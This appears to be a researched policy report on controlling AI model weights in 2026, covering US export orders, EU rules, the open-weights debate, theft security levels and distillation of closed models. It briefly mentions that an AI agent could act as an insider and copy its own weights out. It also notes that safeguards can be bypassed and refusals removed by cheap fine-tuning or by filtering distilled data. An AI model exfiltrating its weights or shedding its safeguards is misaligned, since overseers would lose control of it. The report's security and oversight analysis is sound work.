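In July 2024, the American government first examined systematically whether to restrict open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, reported that the evidence did not justify restrictions at that time, but it did not rule out future ones. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and act if the risks grew.

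In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have put some weights on the export control list for the first time, under the number 4E091. It covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, except models less powerful than the best published one. It excluded published weights. An American company would therefore have needed a licence to send the weights of a powerful closed model to most foreign countries, but could have posted the same weights on the internet for anyone to download.

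In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the list therefore had no entry for model weights when the Trump administration wanted to restrict a model a year later.

### The order of 12 June 2026

The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to cut off access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A US official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg, which reported it in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

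*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) calls the government's order on Anthropic's models the first American export control on an AI model. The government apparently issued it because there was a way around the models' safeguards against hacking. *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic disputed how serious the weakness was and that its models were offline for nearly three weeks. The government had reversed the order by 1 July.

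Commerce sent the letter under a procedure that lets it tell one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The department cited a regulation on military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the requirement to foreigners everywhere. It also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology.

The legal difficulty is whether letting someone use a model counts as an export. American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's country, but only if the technology is "released", which usually means that the person receives it or can inspect it. Customers of Fable 5 get answers to their questions but never see the weights. According to Harvard Law Review, calling that a release would be a considerable stretch, because the Commerce Department has long treated cloud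 computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can reconstruct some of the model's abilities from its answers. However, the same rules do not count giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an engineer can, with much work, reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority for the order plausible but the facts unclear. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the order about a week later. Both sides can therefore still claim to be right about the law, and a future administration could try a similar order.

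### Why an order can't retrieve a published file

The June order took effect within hours because Fable 5 ran only on machines that Anthropic controlled. The government needed to send only one letter, to Anthropic, which had an obvious way to comply.

If Anthropic had instead published the weights on 1 June, the same letter on 12 June could have made it delete the download page but would not have affected copies already downloaded. Neither Anthropic nor the government would have had a list of who held them. Officials would have needed to identify each holder and find a court with power over them, so the order would have achieved less as more people downloaded the model.

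American export rules exclude published software, so publishing a model's weights both makes them impossible to recall and removes them from the rules. Before publication, Commerce has a stronger legal case for controlling weights than for controlling access, because Harvard Law Review and Rozenshtein both regard the weights as the technology itself. A letter sent before an American developer uploaded its model might therefore have a better legal basis than the letter of 12 June, though no court has ruled on such a case.

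After a model's weights are published, a government can still put pressure on companies that are easy to find, for example by ordering American cloud providers to stop hosting the model or by sanctioning its developer. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its trade blacklist, which would have required American companies to seek a licence to use their models. Such measures make a model less convenient for ordinary users, who depend on hosts, but hardly affect a spy agency or criminal group with its own server. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise argues that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

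### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects publishing, and American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publication. If weights count as speech, courts would be suspicious of a rule requiring a licence to publish them.

The nearest precedents concern encryption software, which the US government tried to control in the 1990s. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that requiring a mathematician to get a licence before publishing source code was unconstitutional, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is speech, but said the government may regulate what the code does if it has a strong enough reason.

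Weights fit this precedent imperfectly. A programmer can learn an idea by reading source code, but nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers, and a training process set those numbers rather than a person with something to express. But researchers publish weights so that colleagues can study them, and their papers on how refusals work depend on such access. A court might therefore accept a rule that targets a model's demonstrated ability to build weapons and reject one that targets open publication in general. For a Chinese model, the question becomes whether Americans have a right to receive the weights. The Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive publications from abroad.

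Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether the First Amendment protects publishing weights, and recommends that any licensing system include speech protections regardless. The Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, submit to prompt court review and bear the burden of proof. A regulator of weights could adopt the same requirements. They would slow officials who want to refuse a licence, but without them a court could strike down the system in the first lawsuit.

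A separate statute limits economic sanctions by excluding "informational materials" from the president's emergency powers. Congress created this category for books, films and similar works. The plaintiff in the June lawsuit argued that Fable 5 and its answers fall into this category. If courts agreed, there would be a strong case for protecting published weights too.

### Bills in Congress

Congress had not made testing compulsory by November 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is the bill that would go furthest. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them, and it counts an open release as deployment. Companies that refused would pay at least $1 million a day.

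In January 2025, Hawley proposed banning imports of Chinese AI technology, a ban that could make downloading a Chinese model illegal. Sanctions legislation aimed at foreign copying of American models advanced in July 2026, according to AI Central's *Cui Bono*. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

OpenAI wants a federal law that requires CAISI to evaluate the most capable models and replaces state rules on the same risks. Its June agenda does not distinguish between open and closed models. The June executive order created only voluntary testing, and the administration has since exempted open-weight models from it.

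### How the EU treats open models

Unlike the United States, the European Union imposes binding duties on developers of powerful open models. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models that a developer places on the European market, wherever the developer is based. Offering weights for download in Europe counts as placing the model on the market.

The EU's AI Act exempts developers from some of its technical documentation requirements if they publish a model's weights under a free and open licence. They must still respect copyright and summarise the training data. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, whether or not the weights are public.

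Whether Kimi K3 is above that line depends on how much text Moonshot used. A common estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

With 104 billion active parameters, Kimi K3 would reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations after training on about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot reported using 15.5 trillion for its smaller Kimi K2, so K3 has probably crossed that threshold. It would need about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill and in California's law. These estimates leave out later training, which can be substantial, but a leading open-weight model could easily be covered by the European rules and not the American ones.

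The duties to report incidents and reduce risks suit closed models better than open ones, whose developers cannot see misuse or correct downloaded copies. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code of Practice takes this into account and relies more on safeguards before release and warnings to users.

The rules also don't cover people who remove a model's safeguards. Gomes (2026) observes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant. Under the Commission's guidelines, a change is generally significant if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model at the 10²⁵ threshold, a third is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning Kimi K3 on 100 million tokens, far more than an attacker needs to remove refusals, would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than one fifty-thousandth of that amount.

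### What the Commission can do about a foreign developer

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order the developer to reduce a risk. If that fails, it can order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer outside the Union must also appoint a representative inside it before offering a model with systemic risk.

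These powers are effective against companies that earn money in Europe. Moonshot sells access to its models as well as giving away the weights, and a Chinese developer with paying European customers may prefer filing a risk assessment to being fined. A Chinese developer with no customers or assets in Europe could ignore the fine, since the Commission would need help from Chinese authorities to collect it.

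A European recall order has the same limits as an American one, because users in Europe keep their copies. If a developer declares that it does not offer the model in Europe, the guidelines pass its duties to the company that builds the model into a product for the European market. This gives the Commission a company it can act against, but a small software firm can hardly test a model with trillions of parameters for its ability to help make weapons.

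European law is therefore most useful before a release, when a foreign developer can still lose access to the market. After the release it can influence which models respectable companies use.

### The open-weights letter and its critics

Kimi K3 made these questions urgent in July 2026, because it came close to American models at a fraction of their price. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the administration was considering sanctions against Chinese laboratories. On 22 July, the Little Tech Association wrote to the White House on behalf of 179 start-ups that depend on cheap foreign models. The letter defending open weights, led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, followed two days later.

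*Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) counted 25 signatories on the first day, not including OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend, and the list grew to more than 270 within two weeks. Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that did not sign.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is more moderate than the argument around it. Its signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace. They oppose prohibition and "premature restrictions", but don't say when a restriction would no longer be premature. They argue that open weights let organisations keep control of their data, use cheaper models for easier jobs and avoid dependence on a few suppliers. They also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that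 defenders need models as good as the attackers'.

Amodei replied on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and he called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open models would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked for compulsory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, from every country. He also wanted action against chip smuggling and large-scale distillation.

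He disagreed with the letter mainly about defence. In biology, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine would take years even in the best case, so more access would help attackers more than defenders. The signatories drew mainly on software, where a defender can use the same model to find and repair a flaw. Each side generalised from the field that suited its case, and both could be right about their own field.

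OpenAI's position is less clear. It publishes open-weight models, and its *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) presents them as a way to spread access to AI. Before the company signed the letter, Sam Altman welcomed it and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, denied any part in talks about banning Chinese models, according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva reposted as *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. A spokesperson told Axios that OpenAI supports open models within a national framework, but the company did not explain how the framework would work. The headline that it had united with Anthropic "against open models" therefore overstates what either company proposed.

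### Who gains from restrictions

David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump administration on AI, called this sort of scrutiny regulatory capture, in which established companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. The dispute continued into August. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) describes a long post in which Amodei defended Anthropic's approach to regulation after an investor criticised it on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. The DMV, which issues American driving licences, is known for slow bureaucracy.

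The charge has some merit. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, and they may lose customers to Kimi K3. Even a test that is the same for everyone would be harder for open developers to pass. A closed developer can pass with filters and account checks on its servers, while an open developer has to show that its model is acceptable even after someone has removed the refusals. An open model might therefore fail a test that an equally capable closed model passes.

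But that difference reflects a real difference in risk, and a regulator would have to make the same distinction even if no company stood to gain. Amodei's proposal would also apply to Anthropic's own models first, because they are among the most capable, and it would exempt less capable models from start-ups and universities. Nvidia and the letter's other signatories have interests too. Weeks before signing, Palantir announced a partnership with Nvidia to build open-weight models for American agencies. Motives explain why companies joined a side, but they are poor evidence of whether a given model is dangerous.

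### Does restriction move use to less visible places?

Gomes makes the most general case against restriction. He argues that if governments limit access to models without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to informal channels, foreign providers and smuggled hardware, where nobody can audit them. Governments would then see less, and the risk would not fall in proportion.

He supports this with two main pieces of evidence. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their organisations had forbidden.

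Neither the smuggling case nor the survey concerns restricted weights. The smuggling case proves that some buyers evade a ban on chips, but not that the ban increased the number of chips they received. The survey counts suspected and proven cases together, and it covers office workers, who can open a forbidden website in seconds and face a reprimand at worst. It does not indicate how many people would seek out illegal weights.

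Graylin and Rosenwasser report that within days of the June order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that customers anywhere could run it themselves. A Japanese laboratory also promoted a model as free from the risk of export controls. They also report that Chinese open-weight models had risen from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61 percent among the top models in 2026.

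The announcements show that competitors saw a chance to win customers, but not how many customers moved. Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 well before the order, and most of the rise on OpenRouter came before June. Price is a simpler explanation for that rise, since Chinese models are much cheaper to run. Uren's August figure of 60 percent gives no sign of a jump after the order, although the two shares measure different things. Daily traffic before, during and after the shutdown would be a much better test.

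There is good evidence that individual users switch when a closed model does not do what they need. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 in July because Fable 5's guardrails could not distinguish the company's defensive work from an attack. CEPA similarly writes that the June order hurt cyber defenders. Hugging Face, however, switched because of a safeguard, not a legal restriction.

Restriction can reduce harm even if some users move to unmonitored models. Suppose a user of unmonitored models is three times as likely to cause damage as a user of monitored ones. Closing the monitored service then increases harm only if more than a third of its users move. That share will be high if users can download an equally capable model, and low if the best alternative is a year older.

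The argument is therefore strongest against orders like that of 12 June. Fable 5 was a monitored service, and a customer who left it for a downloaded model could no longer be monitored. The argument is weaker against limits on publishing weights, because people who run a model on their own machines are already unmonitored. If a government stopped one American release, some of its would-be users would download a Chinese model and be no harder to monitor than before, while others would use a hosted service and be easier to monitor. If the stopped model were well ahead of every published one, they would have no equal substitute to download until another developer caught up.

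## Protecting weights from theft

Rules on publication work only while the developer controls whether its model leaves its servers. Theft removes that control, and a government cannot recall a stolen copy any more than a published one. Theft also eliminates the time defenders gain from the capability lag, because a stolen copy is immediately as capable as the original.

### Leaks and thefts so far

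*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, identified one clear case, and arguably a second, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. The first was Meta's LLaMA, which leaked in 2023 through approved researchers. The second was a model from the French developer Mistral that performed close to GPT-4. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024 and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both leaks started with people who had received the weights legitimately, so better defences at the developers' own data centres would not have prevented them.

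Few thefts of weights have become known since, according to the Reuters journalist Alper in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. In the best-known espionage case at a leading developer, an American court convicted a former Google engineer in January 2026 of stealing confidential information about the company's AI technology, rather than weights, to benefit businesses in China. Such know-how is harder to guard than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that it is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that a brief conversation can pass some of it on.

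In spring 2026, US Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine AI developers about the risk of theft (盧, 2026, *中共間諜多招竊取AI技術 美國會促9大AI企業交代防北京滲透措施*). They asked whether the companies were confident they could stop thieves backed by the Chinese state, how many Chinese nationals had access to weights, and whether the companies would tell the government about a theft. The senators requested answers by 20 May.

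On 30 September Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI asking for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to get at their weights illegally, and for a description of their defences. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters. No answers to either set of letters appear to have become public by early December. Banks wrote again in October, this time to the Pentagon, arguing that private companies could not deal with insider threats alone. He named no new case of espionage, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*.

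### Five groups of attackers and five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and collected 38 methods that could help someone steal weights, which it sorted into nine categories. Attackers can break in through software flaws, stolen passwords or weaknesses in the login system, or find a copy that somebody forgot to protect. They can also tamper with a supplier's products, enter the building, eavesdrop on equipment, or bribe, blackmail or plant an employee. The ninth category is specific to AI and includes copying a model through its outputs.

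The experts then estimated which attackers could use each method. RAND divided attackers into five groups by their resources and defined a security level (SL) for each.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
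| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few central copies, restricted ways of using them, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use, four layers |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

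The same state can fall under SL4 or SL5, depending on how badly it wants the model. For SL5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and knowledge well ahead of published research. RAND defines this level cautiously, requiring only that one could plausibly claim the system would stop most such operations.

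A developer has to defend against all nine categories, because a thief needs only one way in. Suppose a thief tries one method from each category, and each attempt independently has a 5 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37 percent. Making one of the nine defences perfect would lower that only to 34 percent. Layers of defence work in the developer's favour, because the thief has to get through all of them. Four independent layers that each stop half of the attempts reaching them let through only one in 16.

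The levels are based on expert judgment, and the experts disagreed most about the highest ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everybody, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The judgments about which attackers can use which methods also date from 2024. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, claims that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed attack has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. If that is even roughly right, criminals with AI tools may now manage attacks that the experts expected only from states. A developer that implemented the SL3 measures would then be safe from fewer groups than the table suggests.

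### Access, encryption and isolation

The simplest defence is to keep fewer copies of the weights and let fewer people reach them. Most staff who work with a model need only its answers or some measurements, which a restricted interface can provide without letting anyone copy the file. Some of the experts in the RAND study insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which would fail even SL2.

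Anthropic introduced stricter security measures in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, under a standard it calls ASL-3. Two people must approve access to the weights, so one stolen password or one dishonest employee is not enough to get them. Staff devices run only software from an approved list. Anthropic counts more than 100 security controls in total, though that count does not measure how strong they are.

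Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but the chips have to decrypt them to run the model. Someone who controls the server could then copy them. Confidential computing prevents this by keeping the decrypted weights in a protected part of the hardware that the rest of the server cannot read. Before the hardware gets the decryption key, it has to prove which software it is running.

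The experts widely agreed that confidential computing was a strategic next step, but it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, part of the protection depends on the server's main processor, and the manufacturers' guarantees do not cover physical attacks.

A developer can also tie the decryption key to the hardware. The key never leaves the chip, so a thief who copies the encrypted file cannot open it elsewhere. SL5 rules out any backup method for recovering the key, because a thief could use that too. As a result, the developer could be locked out if the hardware fails. Thiergart and colleagues also want chips to detect tampering and, if necessary, erase their secrets. Manufacturers need years to develop such features, so a developer has to ask for them well in advance.

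None of this helps if approved software can send the weights out. The draft standard therefore places them in a "weight enclave", an inner network zone with no internet connection. The enclave contains only systems that need direct access to the weights, and they run only code that the developer has tested and signed. Each enclave is in a single building. Isolation makes theft much harder but doesn't rule it out, since RAND's 38 methods include access to disconnected networks.

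### Checks on insiders

Employees already have some of the access that an outsider would have to gain. The draft standard sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. For the upper levels, the employer interviews candidates and people who know them, and monitors employees' work more closely. Only people with the highest clearance may enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, and even they must work in pairs.

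A private company can't investigate its staff as thoroughly as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting is enough against a determined state. They suggest developers may need government contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. This would make the government partly responsible for the security of the companies it assesses.

An AI agent that writes code and runs experiments on the company's systems could also act as an insider and try to copy its own weights to the outside. Thiergart and colleagues expect most defences against states to help here too, but their first draft contains no measures specific to this threat. Grassley and Banks had asked the nine companies whether they would report such an attempt.

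### Limits on outgoing data

Limiting outgoing data makes the size of the weights a defence against theft. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network, however good the attack.

A closed model the size of Kimi K3 would have 1.4 terabytes of weights. Without a limit on outgoing data, a thief could copy them over a connection of one gigabit per second in about 3.1 hours. If the hardware let out only 10 gigabytes a day, copying them would take 140 days.

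The extra time gives the developer more chances to notice. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that the developer has the same chance p of detecting the thief every day. A theft that takes T days then succeeds with probability

(1 − p)^T.

If a thief has a 2 percent chance of being detected each day, a theft that takes three hours almost always succeeds, while one that takes 140 days succeeds about 6 percent of the time.

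A thief can steal a model faster by taking a compressed copy and repairing it with further training. Brown and colleagues compressed a small model of 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, with hardly any loss on a test of general knowledge. They call this 16-fold compression, although 16 ÷ 1.15 is closer to 14. They also suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might be recoverable from 0.1 bits per parameter, a 160-fold compression. The evidence for this is much weaker, because they inferred it from how closely the compressed weights matched the originals rather than from a restored model that worked.

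Both figures are for compression from 16 bits per parameter. A file that already uses 4 bits per parameter, as Kimi K3's does, can't be compressed as much. The table applies the two results to a model the size of Kimi K3, though nobody has shown that they hold for such a model. The percentages are the chance of success if the chance of detection is 2 percent a day.

| Bits per parameter | File size | One exit at 10 GB a day | Four such exits |
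|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,400 GB | 140 days (6%) | 35 days (49%) |
| 1.15 | About 400 GB | 40 days (45%) | 10 days (82%) |
| 0.1 | 35 GB | 3.5 days (93%) | Under a day (98%) |

The last column shows why the limit has to cover the whole organisation. A developer may keep copies in several data centres, with cloud providers and on research machines. If each location has its own allowance, a thief with access to all of them can take a different part of the file from each. More routes out may also give the developer more places to notice the theft, which the table doesn't account for. An employee who walks out with a hard drive avoids the limit, so the higher levels also require bans on personal devices and searches of the premises.

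The harder problem is that a model's output has to leave the servers to reach customers. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user receives ten 500-word pages of text a day. At about six bytes a word, that is 30 kilobytes. A limit of 10 gigabytes a day would cover about 330,000 such users. A service with 100 million users would send out 3 terabytes a day, more than twice the size of the weights. Pictures, sound and video would add far more.

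Most of that traffic goes to honest customers, and a thief could use only the part that reaches accounts they control. The developer can also shrink the legitimate traffic. Text compresses better than weights do, so *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes compressing the answers and setting a stricter limit on traffic. In its most cautious design, the strongest model answers only brief questions from a weaker one, which writes the full reply for the customer.

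The experts in the RAND study argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, others ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Each side has a case, because a limit can be strict on a research system that only needs to send out test results but has to be generous on servers with millions of customers.

Anthropic called its own limits "preliminary" in 2025. They worked partly as an alarm, since unusual traffic could lead the company's security systems to block a transfer. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would find it very hard to finish the theft before anyone noticed. It also found that setting limits had the more modest benefit of forcing it to work out where its data was going.

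### Which level developers have reached

A regulator can't simply look up a developer's security level. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk gave a personal estimate, saying the information was not public. Developers' own labels can also be misleading. Anthropic's ASL-3 and the similarly named SL3 belong to different scales. ASL-3 is mainly meant to protect against sophisticated non-state attackers. SL3 is supposed to stop disgruntled employees, whereas Anthropic listed better protection against sophisticated insiders as work still to do.

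Anthropic has since published more about its security, including a section on notable security controls in its first Risk Report, from February 2026. According to Anthropic, version 3.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 29 April, lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of these reports and approve the reviewers. The trust has a say in choosing the company's board. This arrangement is more independent than a company checking itself, but the trust does not have to request a review. Reviewers who read a report also learn less than a team that tries to steal the weights.

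SL5 is the only level that a regulator can be fairly confident no developer has reached. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could achieve it yet, and the task force behind the draft standard is working towards 2028 or 2029. Security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but this does not commit either company to adopt it. If a developer claims SL3 or SL4, a regulator should ask which kinds of attackers it tested against, who ran the tests and whether the testers got the weights out.

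### What the highest level would cost

The draft standard's largest drawback may be that it slows developers down. It covers development, training and use inside the company, and its network has no outside connections, so a developer could not sell access to the model over the internet from that network. The developer would need either a less protected copy for customers, which a thief would then target, or new hardware that lets customers use the weights without exposing them. RAND recommends developing such hardware.

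Training would slow down too. Developers increasingly want to train one model across several data centres, which have to exchange updates to the weights. For a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, one full set of updates at 16 bits each is 5.6 terabytes. Sending that out of an enclave at 10 gigabytes a day would take 560 days. Thiergart and colleagues propose that staff carry larger transfers on encrypted disks, perhaps once a day, but admit that this may make training across several sites impractical. Researchers would also have to wait for tests and approval before running new code near the weights.

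The financial cost is much less certain. The $1 billion figure is the attacker's budget, and the defender might have to spend more or less than that. A developer would have to pay for shielded buildings, guards, staff vetting, special chips and duplicate equipment from different suppliers. It would also lose time while competitors with weaker security moved ahead. So the task force wants developers to start now on the parts that take longest, such as buildings and chips, so that they can switch to SL5 within six months if they decide they need it.

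That plan saves money only if developers switch before a serious attacker arrives. The task force has in mind a company close to automating its own AI research, whose most valuable model may never have gone on sale. Losing internet access would matter less for such a model, because the company would earn more from using it than from selling it.

### How to account for thefts nobody has noticed

The small number of known thefts is weak evidence that few have happened, since a thief only copies the weights and the victim may not notice. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Even careful developers may take years to discover an intruder.

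How much a regulator can learn from silence depends on the chance that a theft would have come to light. Call that chance d, and let q be the regulator's estimate of the probability of a theft before considering whether anyone has reported one. If there is no report, the probability becomes

q × (1 − d) ÷ [q × (1 − d) + 1 − q].

Suppose q is 20 percent. If nine out of ten thefts become known, hearing of none lowers the probability that one has occurred to about 2 percent. If only one in ten becomes known, the probability is still about 18 percent, and the regulator has learned almost nothing. The 20 percent is invented, but the same contrast appears with other starting values.

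A regulator can roughly estimate d by having a skilled team try to steal a harmless dummy file the same size as the weights. SL4 already calls for such tests. If staff notice only two of 20 staged thefts, a real theft by a patient state agency would probably go unnoticed too. Staff must also report what they find. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) counts any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if no harm has followed. Developers can also hide an identifying mark in the weights, which Brown and colleagues found cheap and effective. The mark would help developers recognise a stolen copy if one turned up.

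The starting estimate q should depend on the thief. If a developer has good evidence of SL3 security, a regulator can consider theft by ordinary criminals unlikely but should assign a much higher probability to theft by a leading state. Small risks also add up across developers and years. If each of five developers has a 5 percent chance of losing a model each year, the chance of at least one theft in two years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, assuming the risks are independent.

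A state that steals a model will probably keep it secret, so the theft gives one powerful organisation an unrestricted copy without making it available to amateurs. The model can still spread further if someone steals it from that state, and RAND lists American intelligence agencies among the organisations that have suffered severe breaches. A single theft is most valuable while the model is ahead of anything people can download, which may be only a few months. But an intruder who remains undetected can take the next model as well, and so keep up with the developer.

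## Copying a model through its outputs

Stealing a model's weights captures the whole model, but a competitor who wants only some of its abilities can train another model on its answers. The competitor can collect these gradually through accounts that look like any other customer's. Limits on outgoing data do little to prevent this, because the developer intends to send answers to its customers.

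### How one model learns from another

The model that supplies the answers is called the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. A developer who distils a closed model works roughly as follows:

1. It collects prompts that call for the abilities it wants, such as programming tasks.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with the teacher's reasoning if it can get it.
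3. It throws out answers that are wrong or unusable.
4. It fine-tunes the student to predict the saved text, token by token.

The student can differ from the teacher in size and design. It already has a great deal of knowledge from its own pretraining, and the teacher's text provides examples of how to apply that knowledge, such as how to split a large programming job into parts. After training on enough of these examples, the student approaches new problems in a similar way to the teacher.

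Many models write out their intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering. These steps are especially useful for training a student model because they include the method, which it can't learn from the answer alone when that is a single number, as it may be for a mathematics problem. Developers of closed models therefore hide most of this text from customers.

The teacher model can also grade the student model's answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training favours the attempts that score well, so the developer needs a way to score them. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek got these scores by having Claude grade answers against lists of criteria.

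Most safeguards stay on the teacher's servers and are not copied. The teacher's refusals do appear among its answers, but the distiller can delete them from the data. Dangerous abilities may still transfer, because general reasoning skill helps with nearly every task, including harmful ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in the company's own research, a distilled model could gain ability in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contained little about either.

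### Permitted and prohibited use

Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when it is a covert, industrial-scale campaign to reproduce a model's abilities without authorisation. Both use the same technique, but they differ in whether the original model's owner agreed and how the distiller got access.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese developer that uses it through a reseller is already breaking the company's terms. That is mainly a matter between the two companies, but paying with stolen cards or using someone else's access keys is fraud whatever the purpose.

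Some critics see a double standard. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's accusations alongside the $1.5 billion the company paid to settle claims that it had downloaded books in bulk from pirate libraries for training. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American developers face lawsuits over their training data and that distilling other companies' systems is common in legitimate research. The comparison matters for deciding who has wronged whom, but it does not change the regulator's problem, which is that the student model may have the teacher's abilities without its safeguards.

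### The accusations of 2026

In February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said the companies had used resellers that spread requests over large networks of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved almost half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a letter to members of the House committee on China, according to Defense One (2026).

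Anthropic first accused Alibaba in June. Its September report gave details of that campaign, the largest it had measured, and of several others.

| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None reported | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
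| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None reported | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None reported | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |

The periods differ, so the two columns don't measure growth precisely. All the counts are Anthropic's own.

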